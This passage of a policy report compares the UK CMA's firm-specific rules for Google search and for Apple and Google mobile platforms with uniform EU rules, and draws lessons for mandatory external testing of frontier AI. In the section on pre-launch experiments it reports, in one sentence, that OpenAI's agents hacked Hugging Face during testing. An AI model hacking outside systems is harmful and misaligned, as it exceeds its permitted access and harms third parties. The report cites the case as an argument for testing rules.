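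Several publishers objected. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, argued that Gemini was part of a plan to "leverage its dominance of search into dominance of AI", according to Press Gazette's *Google Search AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover designated for UK regulation*. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on SMS Investigation into Google's General Search Services* (2025) questioned treating Gemini as an ordinary user of search and pointed out that Google could easily change several of the facts the CMA relied on. This second point is a good objection, since branding and subscription models are business decisions.

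Google wanted the exclusion to be hard to reverse. It argued that the CMA should reconsider only if the key facts changed, for example if Google branded, sold and provided access to Gemini together with Search and Gemini became the leading assistant. The CMA refused to commit to such a list. It said it might reconsider if people used Gemini more for searching, if the assistant's uses changed, or if Google connected Gemini more closely to its search systems.

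Gemini was still outside the designation in June 2026, when the publisher requirement listed it among Google's services "outside of general search". The September proposals did not add it, but they make the exclusion look dated, because the CMA now says that people increasingly use AI assistants as their search service. The CMA's usage figures for Gemini come from the 2025 investigation.

A conduct requirement can sometimes apply to products outside the designated activity, which limits the effect of the exclusion. The Act lets the CMA stop a firm from using its power in search to favour its other services, and the publisher requirement covers Gemini on a similar basis. Google argued that this undermined the purpose of designation, but the CMA disagreed.

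An AI regulator that designated products one at a time would have the same argument whenever a developer put a model into a new product. It would do better to designate the developer and cover all its models above a capability threshold. The publisher requirement is a partial precedent, since it applies to the models behind Google's AI features as well as to the features themselves.

### The publisher requirement

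Websites let Google's crawler, the program that collects web pages, copy their content so that it appears in search results. Google was also using that content in its AI products, and publishers had too little control over that use. The CMA defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so the requirement protects a small blog as well as a newspaper.

The requirement distinguishes between training and grounding. Training means using the content to build or adjust a model, and includes fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model for a particular job. Grounding means consulting the content when answering a question. The binding text is in the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 3 June 2026, and has eight paragraphs, excluding definitions.

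| Paragraph | What the text fixes | What it leaves to Google |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The main duties apply to AI outputs shown to people in the UK | Whether to offer the same protection elsewhere |
| 3 | Publishers can withhold content from training and grounding, in search and in other AI services | The design of the controls |
| 4 | For grounding in search, publishers can withhold a section of a site or a single page | The technical method, if it is effective and efficient |
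| 5 | The controls must keep up with new AI products, and Google must not get around them by acquiring the content elsewhere | How to adapt the controls "in an appropriate way" |
| 6 | Google must explain how it uses the content and what the controls do | The wording, and some commercially sensitive omissions |
| 7 | Google must give publishers clear and detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features | The exact format |
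| 8 | Google must take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and explain how it checks facts | The design of the credits and the checks |
| 9 | Google must not penalise publishers for opting out | Whether to promote its AI features or negotiate deals with publishers |

The text mostly prescribes results and leaves the engineering to Google, but the CMA made paragraph 4 more specific because site-wide control would have been of little use to a publisher that could withdraw only some of its pages. A testing requirement would need many more paragraphs this specific, because outsiders cannot check whether a developer has tested a model properly in the way a publisher can check whether its withdrawn page still appears in an AI Overview.

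### The fair ranking requirement

The fair ranking requirement governs how Google orders and presents unpaid search results, including those within AI Overviews and AI Mode, but does not cover advertisements. Paragraph 4 of the CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* of 17 June 2026 requires Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. Google chooses the criteria, but it may not take into account whether a publisher advertises with it, has another contract with it, has opted out of its AI features or has exercised legal rights against it. It must also apply the same criteria to its own products as to equivalent products from other companies.

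Paragraph 5 relaxes this last duty for new search features. Google can rank a new feature differently while it finds out how useful the feature is, but only for as long as strictly necessary and for no more than six months.

Paragraph 6 requires Google to announce certain ranking changes before it makes them. If publishers can respond, for example by altering their sites, Google must give them at least 30 business days' notice. If they can't, but the change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain it, the minimum is 15 business days. The CMA's final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), gives a policy against websites that hijack the browser's back button as an example of a change that would require 30 business days' notice, and the introduction of BERT, a language model that Google uses to interpret searches, as one that would have required 15.

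Paragraphs 7 to 9 deal with complaints. Publishers must be able to tell Google if a change is damaging a UK market, and to ask it to reconsider action its staff have taken against them. If at least 50 publishers send feedback on a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA within 15 business days. Publishers that Google has manually removed from its index also get a way to settle the dispute outside Google's ordinary complaints process.

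Paragraph 6 is a closer precedent for model releases than the Act's waiting period for mergers, because it makes one company wait a fixed number of working days before changing its own product. The weak point would be deciding which changes count, since Google classifies its own changes and a developer could likewise describe a much more capable model as a minor update. The CMA partly addresses this by making Google report the ranking changes it judged too small to announce and outline its reasons. A developer could keep a similar list of the models it had released without an external test.

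The requirement exempts Google's experiments before launch if they affect only a small share of UK search traffic. This makes sense for ranking, where a small experiment does little harm. A requirement for AI developers would also have to cover testing before launch. A regulator could not assume that this period was safe, because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during testing in July 2026.

### Interpretative notes and compliance reports

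Each of these two requirements comes with interpretative notes, in which the CMA describes conduct that would probably comply and conduct that probably would not. The notes do not bind Google. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google can take a different approach if it can show that it still meets the requirement. It must also report how far it has followed the notes, so it has to explain any departure.

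The notes contain much of the practical detail, including the figures that publishers should receive, such as how often an AI feature displayed their content and how often users clicked through. Under the notes, Google need not remove content that is already in its search models, and it can use withdrawn content that it finds in open-source datasets if the makers of those datasets obtained it legally. Many publishers complained that the dataset exception would let Google ignore their decision to opt out. The CMA replied that such datasets are open to everyone.

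The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* allow Google to apply for an extension to the exemption for new features, although the binding text limits that exemption to six months "in any event". A non-binding note should not be able to loosen a firm limit in a safety rule.

The CMA can update the notes as technology changes. The Act's duty to consult applies to changes in the requirement itself, so updating the notes should be quicker. An AI regulator could use notes to list the tests it currently expects. But a developer could decline a listed test and argue that its own was just as good.

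Google also has to file compliance reports. The CMA set the dates in two notices, both titled *Notice under Section 84(3) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*. Under the notice of 3 June, reports on the publisher requirement are due on 3 January 2027, 3 July 2027 and then every July. Reports on fair ranking are due on the 17th of the same months, under the notice of 17 June. The CMA can amend either timetable by sending Google a further notice.

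In the publisher reports, Google must describe each control, provide data on its use and explain how it has checked that the control works, for example by trying to defeat it. It must also list the AI services it has developed or released and show how the controls apply to them. For fair ranking, it must report how it used the exemption for new features. The nominated officer must declare that they have taken reasonable steps to ensure each report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or non-confidential version.

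These contents would suit AI testing quite well, but an annual timetable would not, because a developer could release several models between reports. Requiring a report for each model would make more sense.

### What changed between the proposals and the final rules

The final decisions summarise the responses to the January proposals and explain what the CMA did about them. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) covers the publisher rules.

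| Subject | January proposal | Final version | Who had asked for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models used in search | Publishers could refuse grounding | They can also refuse training and fine-tuning | Publishers |
| Control over single pages | In the notes, after six months | In the binding text, after nine months | Publishers wanted strong page-level control, Google more time |
| Crediting of sources | "Sufficient" | Clear and accurate, with a clear route to the source | Publishers, who wanted more |
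| Accuracy of AI answers | Google gives figures | Google explains its methods | Google |
| Notice of ranking changes | At least 30 business days | 30 or 15, depending on the change | Google |
| Damage to UK markets | Google investigates and publishes a report | Google passes on complaints and the CMA investigates | Google |
| New search features | General reassurance in the notes | Exemption of up to six months in the binding text | Google, which wanted more |
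| Initial check on compliance | Independent audit | Google's own implementation plan | Google |

Publishers gained more control over their content, but Google avoided several checks on its conduct. The loss of the independent audit is the most worrying change for anyone who wants to copy this procedure for AI. Publishers had supported an audit as a way to build trust, while Google called it inefficient and disproportionate and offered internal processes instead. The CMA decided that a plan from Google, regular reports and the CMA's powers to demand information would be enough at first. It can still commission an outside expert if it has concerns. The equivalent in AI testing would be to let the developer test its own model and call in AISI only if the results looked wrong.

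The CMA did not accept all of Google's objections. Google said that control over single pages would force it to crawl websites constantly, which would be expensive. The CMA saw no evidence of this and noted that Google already offered similar controls for other purposes. Google then confirmed that it could do the work in nine months. It also said that control over fine-tuning could damage its ability to innovate, but later told the CMA that it did not expect to need an additional control. If the CMA had accepted these objections when Google first made them, it would have written a weaker rule.

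The discussions also made the process less open. Google made several of its arguments to the CMA in private submissions or emails, and the CMA left parts of them out of its published decisions as confidential. Publishers had roundtables and a public consultation, but they could not respond to arguments they had not seen. With AI, there would be better reasons for secrecy, and outsiders would see even less.

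The CMA did not require Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, which was what many publishers most wanted. The BBC, the Guardian's owner and the internet company Cloudflare were among those who thought separate crawlers would work better than controls that Google operated itself. The CMA considered the two options comparably effective but expected separate crawlers to cost much more. It added that, even with separate crawlers, it would have to monitor how Google used the content internally.

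Some publishers also said they needed to stay in AI Overviews, so a right to opt out would not get them a fair price. The CMA thought the right would improve their bargaining position. It has since repeated that it will bring forward work on payment for content if the requirement proves insufficient.

Google argued that parts of the requirement could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals", an objection that bears directly on the choice between firm-specific and uniform rules. The CMA replied that, in general, the rule deals with problems arising from Google's position in search, which its rivals do not share. But it accepted Google's point about the accuracy of AI answers. If only Google published accuracy figures, readers could not compare them with anyone else's, and Google might suffer for being open.

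The same difficulty would arise if only one AI developer had to publish its test results. A regulator could still act on the results, but customers would have nothing to compare them with. This is a reason to make publication a uniform duty even if the tests are specific to each firm.

The CMA's treatment of costs and benefits is more encouraging for a safety regulator, which would also struggle to measure the benefits of its rules. Google argued that the CMA had overstated the benefits of the publisher requirement. The CMA admitted that it could not state the benefits precisely, but it judged them potentially very large and imposed the requirement.

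### Whether tailored rules are fast

The CMA's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, described the revised user choice proposals as "responding quickly to the rise of AI assistants". But the CMA took 505 days from opening the investigation to imposing its first requirement on Google, which is slow by the standards of AI. In that time Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and announced Mythos. That makes at least six significant models, although Opus 4.1 was a fairly small step.

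Google had six more months to comply. Some publishers thought this was too long because Google could build on its existing systems. In roughly the same six months, OpenAI's models went from failing AISI's network test to passing it. A cyber test that a regulator chose at the start of that period could therefore have been too easy by the time the developer had to run it.

The first requirements took longer partly because the CMA had to designate Google beforehand. That took 269 of the 505 days, and the CMA need not repeat it before October 2030. The CMA then took 110 days to publish its proposals and 126 more to consult and decide. It could have saved some of this time by consulting on the first requirements alongside the designation, as the Act allows. Instead, in June 2025, it published a roadmap of measures it might take.

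The later requirements are only weak evidence that the process speeds up. The CMA imposed the fair ranking and data portability rules two weeks after the publisher rule, but it had proposed all three on the same day. The user choice requirement was part of the same package, but the CMA had to consult on it again 238 days later, partly because people had begun using AI assistants for search before the rule was finished.

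That second round was shorter, however. The CMA allowed 16 days for comments and planned to decide within about 14 weeks of publishing the revised proposals. If it meets that schedule, a regulator that already knows the firm and the subject can make a substantial revision in a little over three months. Nobody can yet say how long it takes to change a requirement already in force. By 4 August, the only update to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) was a summary of the rules.

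A proposal can also have an effect before it becomes binding. By 18 March 2026, seven weeks after the CMA published its proposals, Google (2026) had responded publicly and announced that it was developing a way for websites to opt out of AI features in search. It expected to launch part of this in June, months before the legal deadline. AI developers might also start preparing for a test as soon as a regulator proposed it, although Google faced an upcoming legal duty and had good reason to try to shape it.

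Some of the delay is also the CMA's choice. It promised to hold a public consultation, which the Act does not require, before adding Gemini to the list of products covered by the search designation. Consulting is fair to Google and its competitors, but it will take time. Designating AI assistants as a separate activity would require a new investigation of up to nine months.

As search changed, the requirements worked best where the CMA had written them in general terms. When Google announced on 19 May 2026 that it would add AI agents and other new features to search, the CMA did not need to amend the fair ranking rule, which applies to unpaid results within any generative AI feature in search. A statute in equally general terms would have worked just as well, so the case for firm-specific rules depends on how fast a regulator can revise the details. Judging by the user choice proposals, a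 revision would take the CMA about three months, which is longer than OpenAI took to go from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

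## Apple and Google mobile platforms: negotiated commitments beside uniform EU rules

The CMA tried a faster route for mobile platforms by accepting commitments from Apple and Google before writing any conduct requirements for app stores. The commitments took effect 161 days after the CMA designated the two firms, compared with 419 days after designation for the first conduct requirement on Google search. Most respondents to the CMA's consultation opposed relying on commitments. The EU regulates the same conduct by both firms through one list of duties, so mobile platforms allow a fairly direct comparison of firm-specific and uniform rules.

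### Two designations on the same day

The CMA opened separate investigations into Apple and Google on 23 January 2025 and designated both firms on 22 October. Each designation covers a "mobile platform", which consists of the firm's operating systems for phones and tablets, its app distribution, and its browser and browser engine (the software that turns a web page's code into something people can use). Under the CMA's *Notice under section 14(2) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Apple's designation also covers the features that voice assistants and digital wallets depend on, but not the phones themselves or the apps people run on them. Google's designation, like Apple's, ends on 22 October 2030, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Designates Google’s Mobile Platform for Five Years* (2026).

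Apple's platform has 50% to 60% of the UK market and Google's has 40% to 50%, according to the CMA's *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Apple’s Mobile Platform* (2025). The CMA found that Google put only limited pressure on Apple, despite their similar shares. People rarely switch between iPhones and Android phones, so a business that wants to reach everyone needs an app on both platforms and has to accept both firms' terms. Apple also bans other app stores and browser engines from its devices, and a revenue-sharing agreement between the two companies weakened competition further. The CMA did not expect AI to end Apple's market power within five years.

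These findings help explain why the CMA investigated the two firms in parallel. When it opened the cases, it described British consumers as facing a "binary choice" between two ecosystems (*Strategic Market Status Investigations into Apple's and Google's mobile ecosystems*, 2025). Each designation applies to one firm, so rules for Apple alone would not have helped app developers who depend on Google's Play Store. An AI regulator would have a similar reason to designate the leading AI developers together, because if it restricted only one, customers could get much the same capability from another.

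As the CMA stressed at the time, designation was not a finding of wrongdoing and created no immediate duties.

### What Apple and Google promised

In July 2025 the CMA (2025) expected to begin consulting on its first measures that autumn. Instead, on 10 February 2026, it published commitments that Apple and Google had offered and gave the public three weeks to comment. It published the final versions on 1 April, and they took effect that day.

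| Subject | Commitment | Main changes after consultation |
|---|---|---|
| App review | Check apps fairly, objectively and transparently before listing them | Both firms will publish more figures on how long reviews take |
| Ranking | Rank apps fairly and objectively in app store searches | Google will not favour an app solely because it is likely to earn Google more money |
| Use of data | Do not use developers' data unfairly, for example to build competing apps | Apple extended this to data that it holds from running the App Store |
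| Access to iPhone and iPad features (Apple only) | Consider developers' requests fairly and objectively | Apple will explain how it applied its criteria when it refuses a request |

Some of this wording leaves the firms considerable freedom. Google can still use revenue as one factor when it ranks apps, because it promised only that it would not rely "solely" on revenue. Apple can refuse a developer access to a feature if the request does not fit its confidential "platform priorities". The developer will receive an explanation but cannot check it against those priorities.

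The CMA explained in a response to the consultation why it chose commitments over conduct requirements. Both firms already had procedures for reviewing and ranking apps, and developers' main complaint was that they could not see how these worked or trust them. The CMA therefore wanted to put existing practice in writing, improve it in places and make the firms report on it. It thought commitments would achieve similar results much sooner and free its staff to work on other problems.

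The CMA received 53 responses, 34 of them from individuals and small developers. Most respondents wanted conduct requirements instead of commitments. They doubted that anyone could enforce the commitments and pointed to the two firms' past conduct in other countries. Which? (2026), a British consumer organisation, worried about the precedent of accepting "a weaker level of intervention". Several respondents agreed with the CMA and called the commitments pragmatic.

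The CMA had previously been less willing to accept such commitments. In 2023 it consulted on commitments Google had offered in an older competition case about Google's requirement that some developers use its billing system. The CMA rejected the offer after reading the responses.

### Whether the commitments bind

Accounts give different impressions of the commitments' legal force. TechRepublic's *Apple and Google Agree to UK App Store Reforms After UK Pressure* said the agreement was no "handshake deal", because the CMA had secured the right to monitor compliance. PPC Land's *UK watchdog lets Apple and Google write their own rulebook* complained that the companies would police themselves. *The UK digital markets regime in action*, by the law firm Kennedys, said the commitments fell outside the Act's statutory mechanisms.

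The commitments are not legally binding, as Kennedys says. The CMA confirmed that Apple and Google had not given them under section 36 or 56 of the Act, the two sections that make commitments binding. It said it had chosen not to prioritise conduct requirements for the time being, and acknowledged that the main drawback was the "lack of direct enforcement".

If Apple breaks one of these commitments, the CMA cannot fine it for doing so or ask a court to enforce the commitment. A developer that loses money as a result cannot sue under the Act either.

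TechRepublic was right, however, that the CMA can monitor the firms. For example, it could order Apple to demonstrate its ranking algorithm even though no conduct requirement is in force. Apple could be fined for refusing to show the CMA whether it had broken a promise, although breaking the promise would carry no penalty.

Other laws also cover some of the conduct described in the commitments. Regulations already require online platforms to give business users at least 15 days' notice of changes to their terms, and both firms' commitments refer to these regulations.

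The CMA had no quick way to make the commitments binding. No conduct requirement existed for mobile platforms, so there was no breach to investigate, and a competition investigation would have taken up to nine months. A law on AI testing could fill this gap by letting the regulator accept a binding commitment from a designated developer at any time.

### Measuring compliance

The CMA relies on complaints from developers, figures the firms publish, and further figures they supply in confidence. It can use its formal powers if these are not enough. Some respondents asked for an independent audit. The CMA replied that its own oversight would provide independent scrutiny.

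The public figures mostly measure speed. Apple aims to review 90% of submissions within 24 hours. It will publish the percentage of submissions it reviews within four days and the percentage of UK developers' appeals it completes within 60 days. Google will publish its average and median review times and the time within which it completes 99% of reviews. These figures would reveal long delays, but not whether a firm had rejected competitors' apps unfairly. The CMA also receives confidential information about the signals that determine an app's ranking and their weights, which should be more useful for judging fairness.

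The first half-yearly reports were due by 30 September 2026, and the CMA promised to publish its own assessment before the end of the year. Its case page, *Apple's mobile platform*, listed no assessment in early December, so there are no published monitoring results to judge whether the commitments have worked.

If the commitments fail, the CMA says it will move quickly to impose conduct requirements. It would still have to consult first, but it expects the consultation to be short when it can base the requirement on an existing commitment. The CMA repeats this warning on its mobile platforms programme page.

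Even a short process would leave a long gap between unfair conduct and a rule against it. Suppose Google began ranking apps unfairly in July 2026. The first half-yearly report covers only the period to the end of June, so the problem might not appear until the annual report, due by 31 March 2027, unless a developer complained sooner. If the CMA then took 14 weeks to impose a requirement, as it planned for its revised rule on choosing a search engine, the requirement would come in July 2027, and the CMA could punish only what Google did after that.

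### The proposals on steering

The commitments did not cover steering, in which a developer uses its app to direct customers to another place to pay, often at a lower price. Apple generally forbids this in the UK for digital goods such as subscriptions and in-game items. It charges a headline commission of 30% on sales through its own payment system, or 15% for developers with low sales. Apps that sell physical goods and services, such as groceries or taxi rides, can already use other payment systems and pay no commission.

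Google had restricted steering without banning it. On 24 June 2026 it announced terms that allowed more steering but added conditions and new fees, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The CMA’s Steering Fee Framework for Apple and Google*. Six days later, the CMA proposed a conduct requirement on steering for each firm.

The draft for Apple is in the CMA's *Steering Conduct Requirement* (2026). The CMA thought that lifting the ban would achieve little by itself, because Apple could still discourage steering with fees, warnings or awkward designs. The draft therefore deals with each of these:

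- **Links:** Apple could block a link to an outside payment page only if this was strictly necessary to prevent malware, fraud, unlawful content or content harmful to children.
- **Warnings:** Apple could show one neutrally worded screen telling customers that they were leaving its payment system.
- **Design:** Customers would have to find the outside option as easy to see and use as Apple's own.
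- **Retaliation:** Apple could not treat developers worse in app review or search rankings because they had used steering.
- **Fees:** Apple could charge a fee only if the customer bought something within seven days of reaching the outside page, with a partial exception for subscriptions.

The rule against retaliation would make part of the April commitments enforceable, though only for developers who use steering.

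The fee rules are the most contentious part. The CMA's draft would require Apple to calculate the fee from its relevant costs and the value that the App Store gives developers, after adjusting for Apple's market power and the value that developers' apps give Apple. The CMA did not propose a figure, but the fee would have to be simple to administer, and Apple would have to satisfy the CMA that it was fair and reasonable.

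Apple called the proposals "highly intrusive" and said they amounted to price regulation (iClarified, *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation*, 2026). Price regulation is a reasonable description of the fee rules, since they would limit what Apple could charge. The consumer group Which? supported the right to steer but wanted a simpler fee based on recovering costs. The CMA accepted that estimating value could be complex and somewhat subjective. It also noted that Apple had so far been unable to provide evidence of the scale and cost of its App Store investments.

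Apple also argued that steering would expose customers to fraud and weaken their privacy. The CMA answered that Apple already allows outside payment for physical goods, and said it had seen no robust evidence of harm in countries that permit steering for digital ones. An AI regulator could reason the same way. If a developer said that giving its model to government testers was too great a security risk, the regulator could ask which commercial partners already had it.

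The consultation closed on 28 July, and the CMA published the responses on 14 August. mobilegamer.biz's *UK regulators could force Apple and Google to remove steering restrictions* (2026) suggested that rules might arrive by the end of the year, but the CMA had announced no decision by early December. Apple's requirement would take effect three months after the CMA imposed it, so British developers will probably have to wait until at least March 2027. Apple would then have to report every three months, twice as often as under the commitments.

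The CMA has also proposed a conduct requirement to give other companies access to the iPhone's contactless payment chip. It published the proposal on 20 October 2026 and the responses on 2 December.

### The same conduct under EU law

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies the same list of obligations to every company designated as a "gatekeeper", though some obligations concern only particular services such as app stores. A company is presumed to be a gatekeeper if it exceeds certain thresholds, mainly either annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion or a market value of €75 billion, together with 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The company can try to rebut this presumption. Once the European Commission has designated it, it has six months to comply.

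The EU law began to apply on 2 May 2023. The Commission designated Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, on 6 September 2023, and both had to comply by 7 March 2024, 310 days after the law began to apply. By 5 December 2026, the CMA had spent 681 days on mobile platforms and had not yet imposed a conduct requirement.

| Conduct | UK in early December 2026 | EU obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Access to app stores | Non-binding commitment on app review | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
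| Ranking | Non-binding commitment | No favouring of the gatekeeper's own products |
| Developers' data | Non-binding commitment | No use of their non-public data to compete with them |
| Access to phone features | Non-binding commitment from Apple to consider requests fairly | Free and effective access to features that the gatekeeper's own products use |
| Steering | Proposed requirement, with a regulated fee | Developers can promote outside offers free of charge |
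| Other app stores | CMA is monitoring developments | Gatekeepers must allow them |

The EU's duties are clearly stronger on paper, but Apple's compliance with them has fallen short. The Commission opened an investigation into Apple's steering rules on 25 March 2024, less than three weeks after the compliance deadline. On 23 April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from freely telling customers about cheaper offers. The fine was less than 0.2% of Apple's annual revenue, and the legal maximum is 10%. Apple changed its EU terms in June 2025 and challenged the fine in court the following month.

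European developers therefore had a right to steer more than a year before the Commission penalised Apple for obstructing it. British developers have had no such right, but the CMA has been able to learn from the EU's experience. Developers and Apple both told the CMA that fee structures elsewhere were too complicated, and the British draft includes a duty to keep fees simple.

Apple has also responded to the EU's rules by delaying products. In June 2024 it said that EU customers would have to wait for several features, including its Apple Intelligence AI tools and iPhone Mirroring, which lets people use their phone from a Mac. It blamed uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU in spring 2025. In September 2025 Apple launched live translation through its AirPods earphones, again not offering it to EU customers at first. It is hard to tell how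 many of these delays the law made necessary, because Apple chose what to hold back and was campaigning against the law at the time.

The EU found that it also needed firm-specific rules on access to phone features. The Commission can specify how one gatekeeper must comply with certain obligations, and it aims to do so within six months. It opened two proceedings of this kind on Apple in September 2024 and decided both on 19 March 2025. One decision covers nine features that connect iPhones to other companies' devices, such as headphones and smartwatches. The other sets out how Apple must handle developers' requests for access, including the deadlines. Apple challenged these decisions too, and complained that it would have to give features away to companies that did not face the same rules.

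The second decision covers the same subject as one of Apple's British commitments. In the UK, Apple promised to update developers on their requests within four weeks, but the CMA declined to ask for fixed deadlines for deciding them. The EU's version is binding and took six months to write. The British version took effect 50 days after the CMA published the first draft, although Apple and the CMA had presumably been discussing it for some time already.

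The EU's experience suggests a way to combine the two approaches in AI. Parliament could require every frontier developer to allow adequate external testing, then let a regulator specify what that means for a particular company. The general duty would apply while the regulator worked out the details, so a developer could not delay testing until it had a tailored rule. Six months would still be too long to specify a test for a single model.

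### Speed, enforcement and the government's steer

The CMA's critics suspect that it chose speed over enforcement partly for political reasons. There is some evidence for this. In January 2025, two days before the CMA opened the mobile investigations, ministers replaced its chair with Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's UK business. In May 2025 the government issued a strategic steer, a non-binding statement of ministers' priorities, in which it asked the CMA to support growth and investment, act proportionately and take account of what regulators in other countries were doing.

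CCIA, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google, soon cited the steer when calling for clearer limits on which services the regime could cover. The law firm Steptoe, in *CMA completes its initial designations in mobile ecosystems and search*, considered the regime's future uncertain because of the government's efforts to cut regulation and attract investment, including from American technology companies.

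The CMA's approach to mobile platforms is consistent with the steer. The CMA says it takes account of measures in other countries when deciding where to act, and it described the commitments as the "swiftest and most pragmatic" way to deal with developers' concerns. Steptoe's *The United Kingdom Competition and Markets Authority demurs from imposing conduct requirements* notes that this was the first decision of its kind under the new regime, which made the choice of a voluntary measure more conspicuous.

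But the steer cannot fully explain the difference, because it was already in force when the CMA imposed three binding requirements on Google search and proposed the steering rules that Apple finds so intrusive. The cost to the firm seems to matter more. Apple and Google could promise fair app reviews without giving up much revenue, while steering puts a commission of up to 30% at risk. Apple was unlikely to volunteer a fair fee on terms that the CMA would accept.

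The speed argument is also stronger for some subjects than for others. The CMA dealt with fair ranking twice in the first half of 2026. For Google search, it imposed a binding requirement 140 days after proposing it and gave Google another six months to comply. For app stores, it had commitments in force within 50 days, so developers gained some protection about nine months sooner than they would have under a similar requirement. This was a sensible choice if the firms keep their word, but developers will have lost that time and more if they do not.

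Accepting commitments also didn't obviously speed up the CMA's other work. It had hoped to save resources for more pressing problems, but it published its steering proposals about eight months after designation and hasn't yet decided on them. In March, the consumer group Which? had complained about the delay to steering. The proposals might have taken even longer without the commitments.

### Testing promises by AI developers

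The CMA has described several situations where it would be unlikely to pursue commitments. These are a useful checklist for AI testing, where Britain already relies on voluntary agreements between developers and AISI.

| Warning sign | Apple's and Google's commitments | AI developers' testing promises |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator and the firm want different things | The firms already claimed to review and rank apps fairly | Both want to find flaws, but a test that delays a release costs the developer money |
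| The firm has little incentive to change | The CMA can threaten a conduct requirement | No British regulator can threaten a testing requirement |
| Compliance is hard to observe | Speed is easy to measure, fairness is harder | AISI knows whether it has received a model, but may not know whether it is the right version |
| The firm can easily get round the promise | Google can still consider revenue when ranking apps | A developer can call a new model a minor update |
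| The firm's record does not inspire confidence | Respondents cited both firms' conduct in other countries | Anthropic gave AISI Mythos but withheld Mythos 5.1 |

The most serious weakness of these commitments as a model for frontier AI testing is that no threat would back them. The CMA decided to trust Apple and Google largely because it could detect a broken promise and then impose a rule, so calling the British app store commitments voluntary understates the pressure behind them. AISI has no such powers, and when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 the government could only negotiate. Copying the commitments' wording into an agreement with an AI developer would not create the same pressure.

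A broken testing promise may also be impossible to put right. If Apple ranks an app unfairly, it can correct the ranking, and the app's developer loses some sales in the meantime. An AI developer cannot undo the release of a dangerous open-weight model. The CMA's plan to watch for problems and write a rule afterwards therefore suits app stores much better than it would suit the release of such a model.

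Commitments would still have a place in an AI testing law. A developer might offer more than the regulator could reasonably demand, such as access to a model during training, and a formal process could discourage such offers. When the regulator accepted one, it could also consult on a fallback requirement, which it could then impose without a new consultation as soon as the developer broke the commitment.

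The regulator could also adopt the steering draft's burden of proof, under which Apple would have to show that its fee was fair and keep records good enough to prove it. An AI developer would likewise have to show, before release, that external testers had received the right version of the model and enough time to examine it. Officials would then not have to prove that a test was inadequate when only the developer held the information needed to do so.

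A developer could still respond as Apple did in the EU and keep a product off the market. If the model is dangerous, the regulator may want that delay. The delay would be less welcome if other countries had the model and British companies could not use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. Parliament would have to decide how much delay to accept in exchange for a test.

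## Uniform duties on AI developers in the EU, California and New York

The EU regulates AI developers much as it regulates app stores, with one list of duties for every company above a threshold. California has a similar law, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. None of the three laws specifies a test that a developer must run. The EU law is not completely uniform, because officials can order a single company to give them access to one of its models, on terms written for that case.

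### Which models the EU law covers

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model falls into this group if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission designates it (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. Under *Article 51*, it presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). In early 2025 the European Commission estimated that training on this scale cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were doing it.

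A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities do not present a systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the duties also apply to open-source models, whose files anyone can download.

Unlike the CMA's regime, the Act has no turnover condition, so it covers a small laboratory as soon as its model crosses the threshold. The laboratory must notify the Commission even earlier, when it knows it is developing such a model.

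### The duty to test and the Code of Practice

Article 55 contains the main testing duty. Developers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and carry out and document adversarial testing, according to the Future of Life Institute's text of *Article 55*. The duty is the same for every developer, but the article does not name any protocols or tools, so each developer has to work out what the state of the art requires.

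A voluntary Code of Practice fills in some of the detail. Independent experts drafted its chapter on safety and security over nine months in 2024 and 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the chapter, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide that the evaluation group METR produced for laboratory staff. Each signatory must write a safety framework and send it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the text.

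| Subject | What the Code fixes | What it leaves to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk levels | The framework must define tiers of risk and say when a risk is acceptable | Where the tiers begin and what counts as acceptable |
| Tests during development | The developer runs lighter tests at trigger points | The trigger points, such as a date or an amount of computing power |
| Full assessment | It takes place before the model goes on the market | The choice of tests |
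| Outside evaluators | They test each new model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one | Which evaluators to use |
| Evaluators' access | It must be adequate, with at least 20 business days recommended | Whether "adequate" includes a version with few safeguards |
| Forecasts | The developer estimates when its models will reach a higher risk tier | The method |

The recommended 20 business days match the period in the hypothetical requirement for Developer A, so a uniform code can be quite specific. The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models is riskier, because a developer could use it to pass off a new model as a minor update.

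The forecasts would be worth copying, because a regulator that knew when a developer next expected its models to get much better at hacking could prepare a harder test in advance.

Meta declined to sign the Code but still has to comply with Article 55. Kodama and Chen note that the Commission expects a developer in this position to explain how its own measures meet the duty, for instance by comparing them with the Code. The developer may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing is voluntary, but refusing has consequences, unlike refusing an agreement with AISI.

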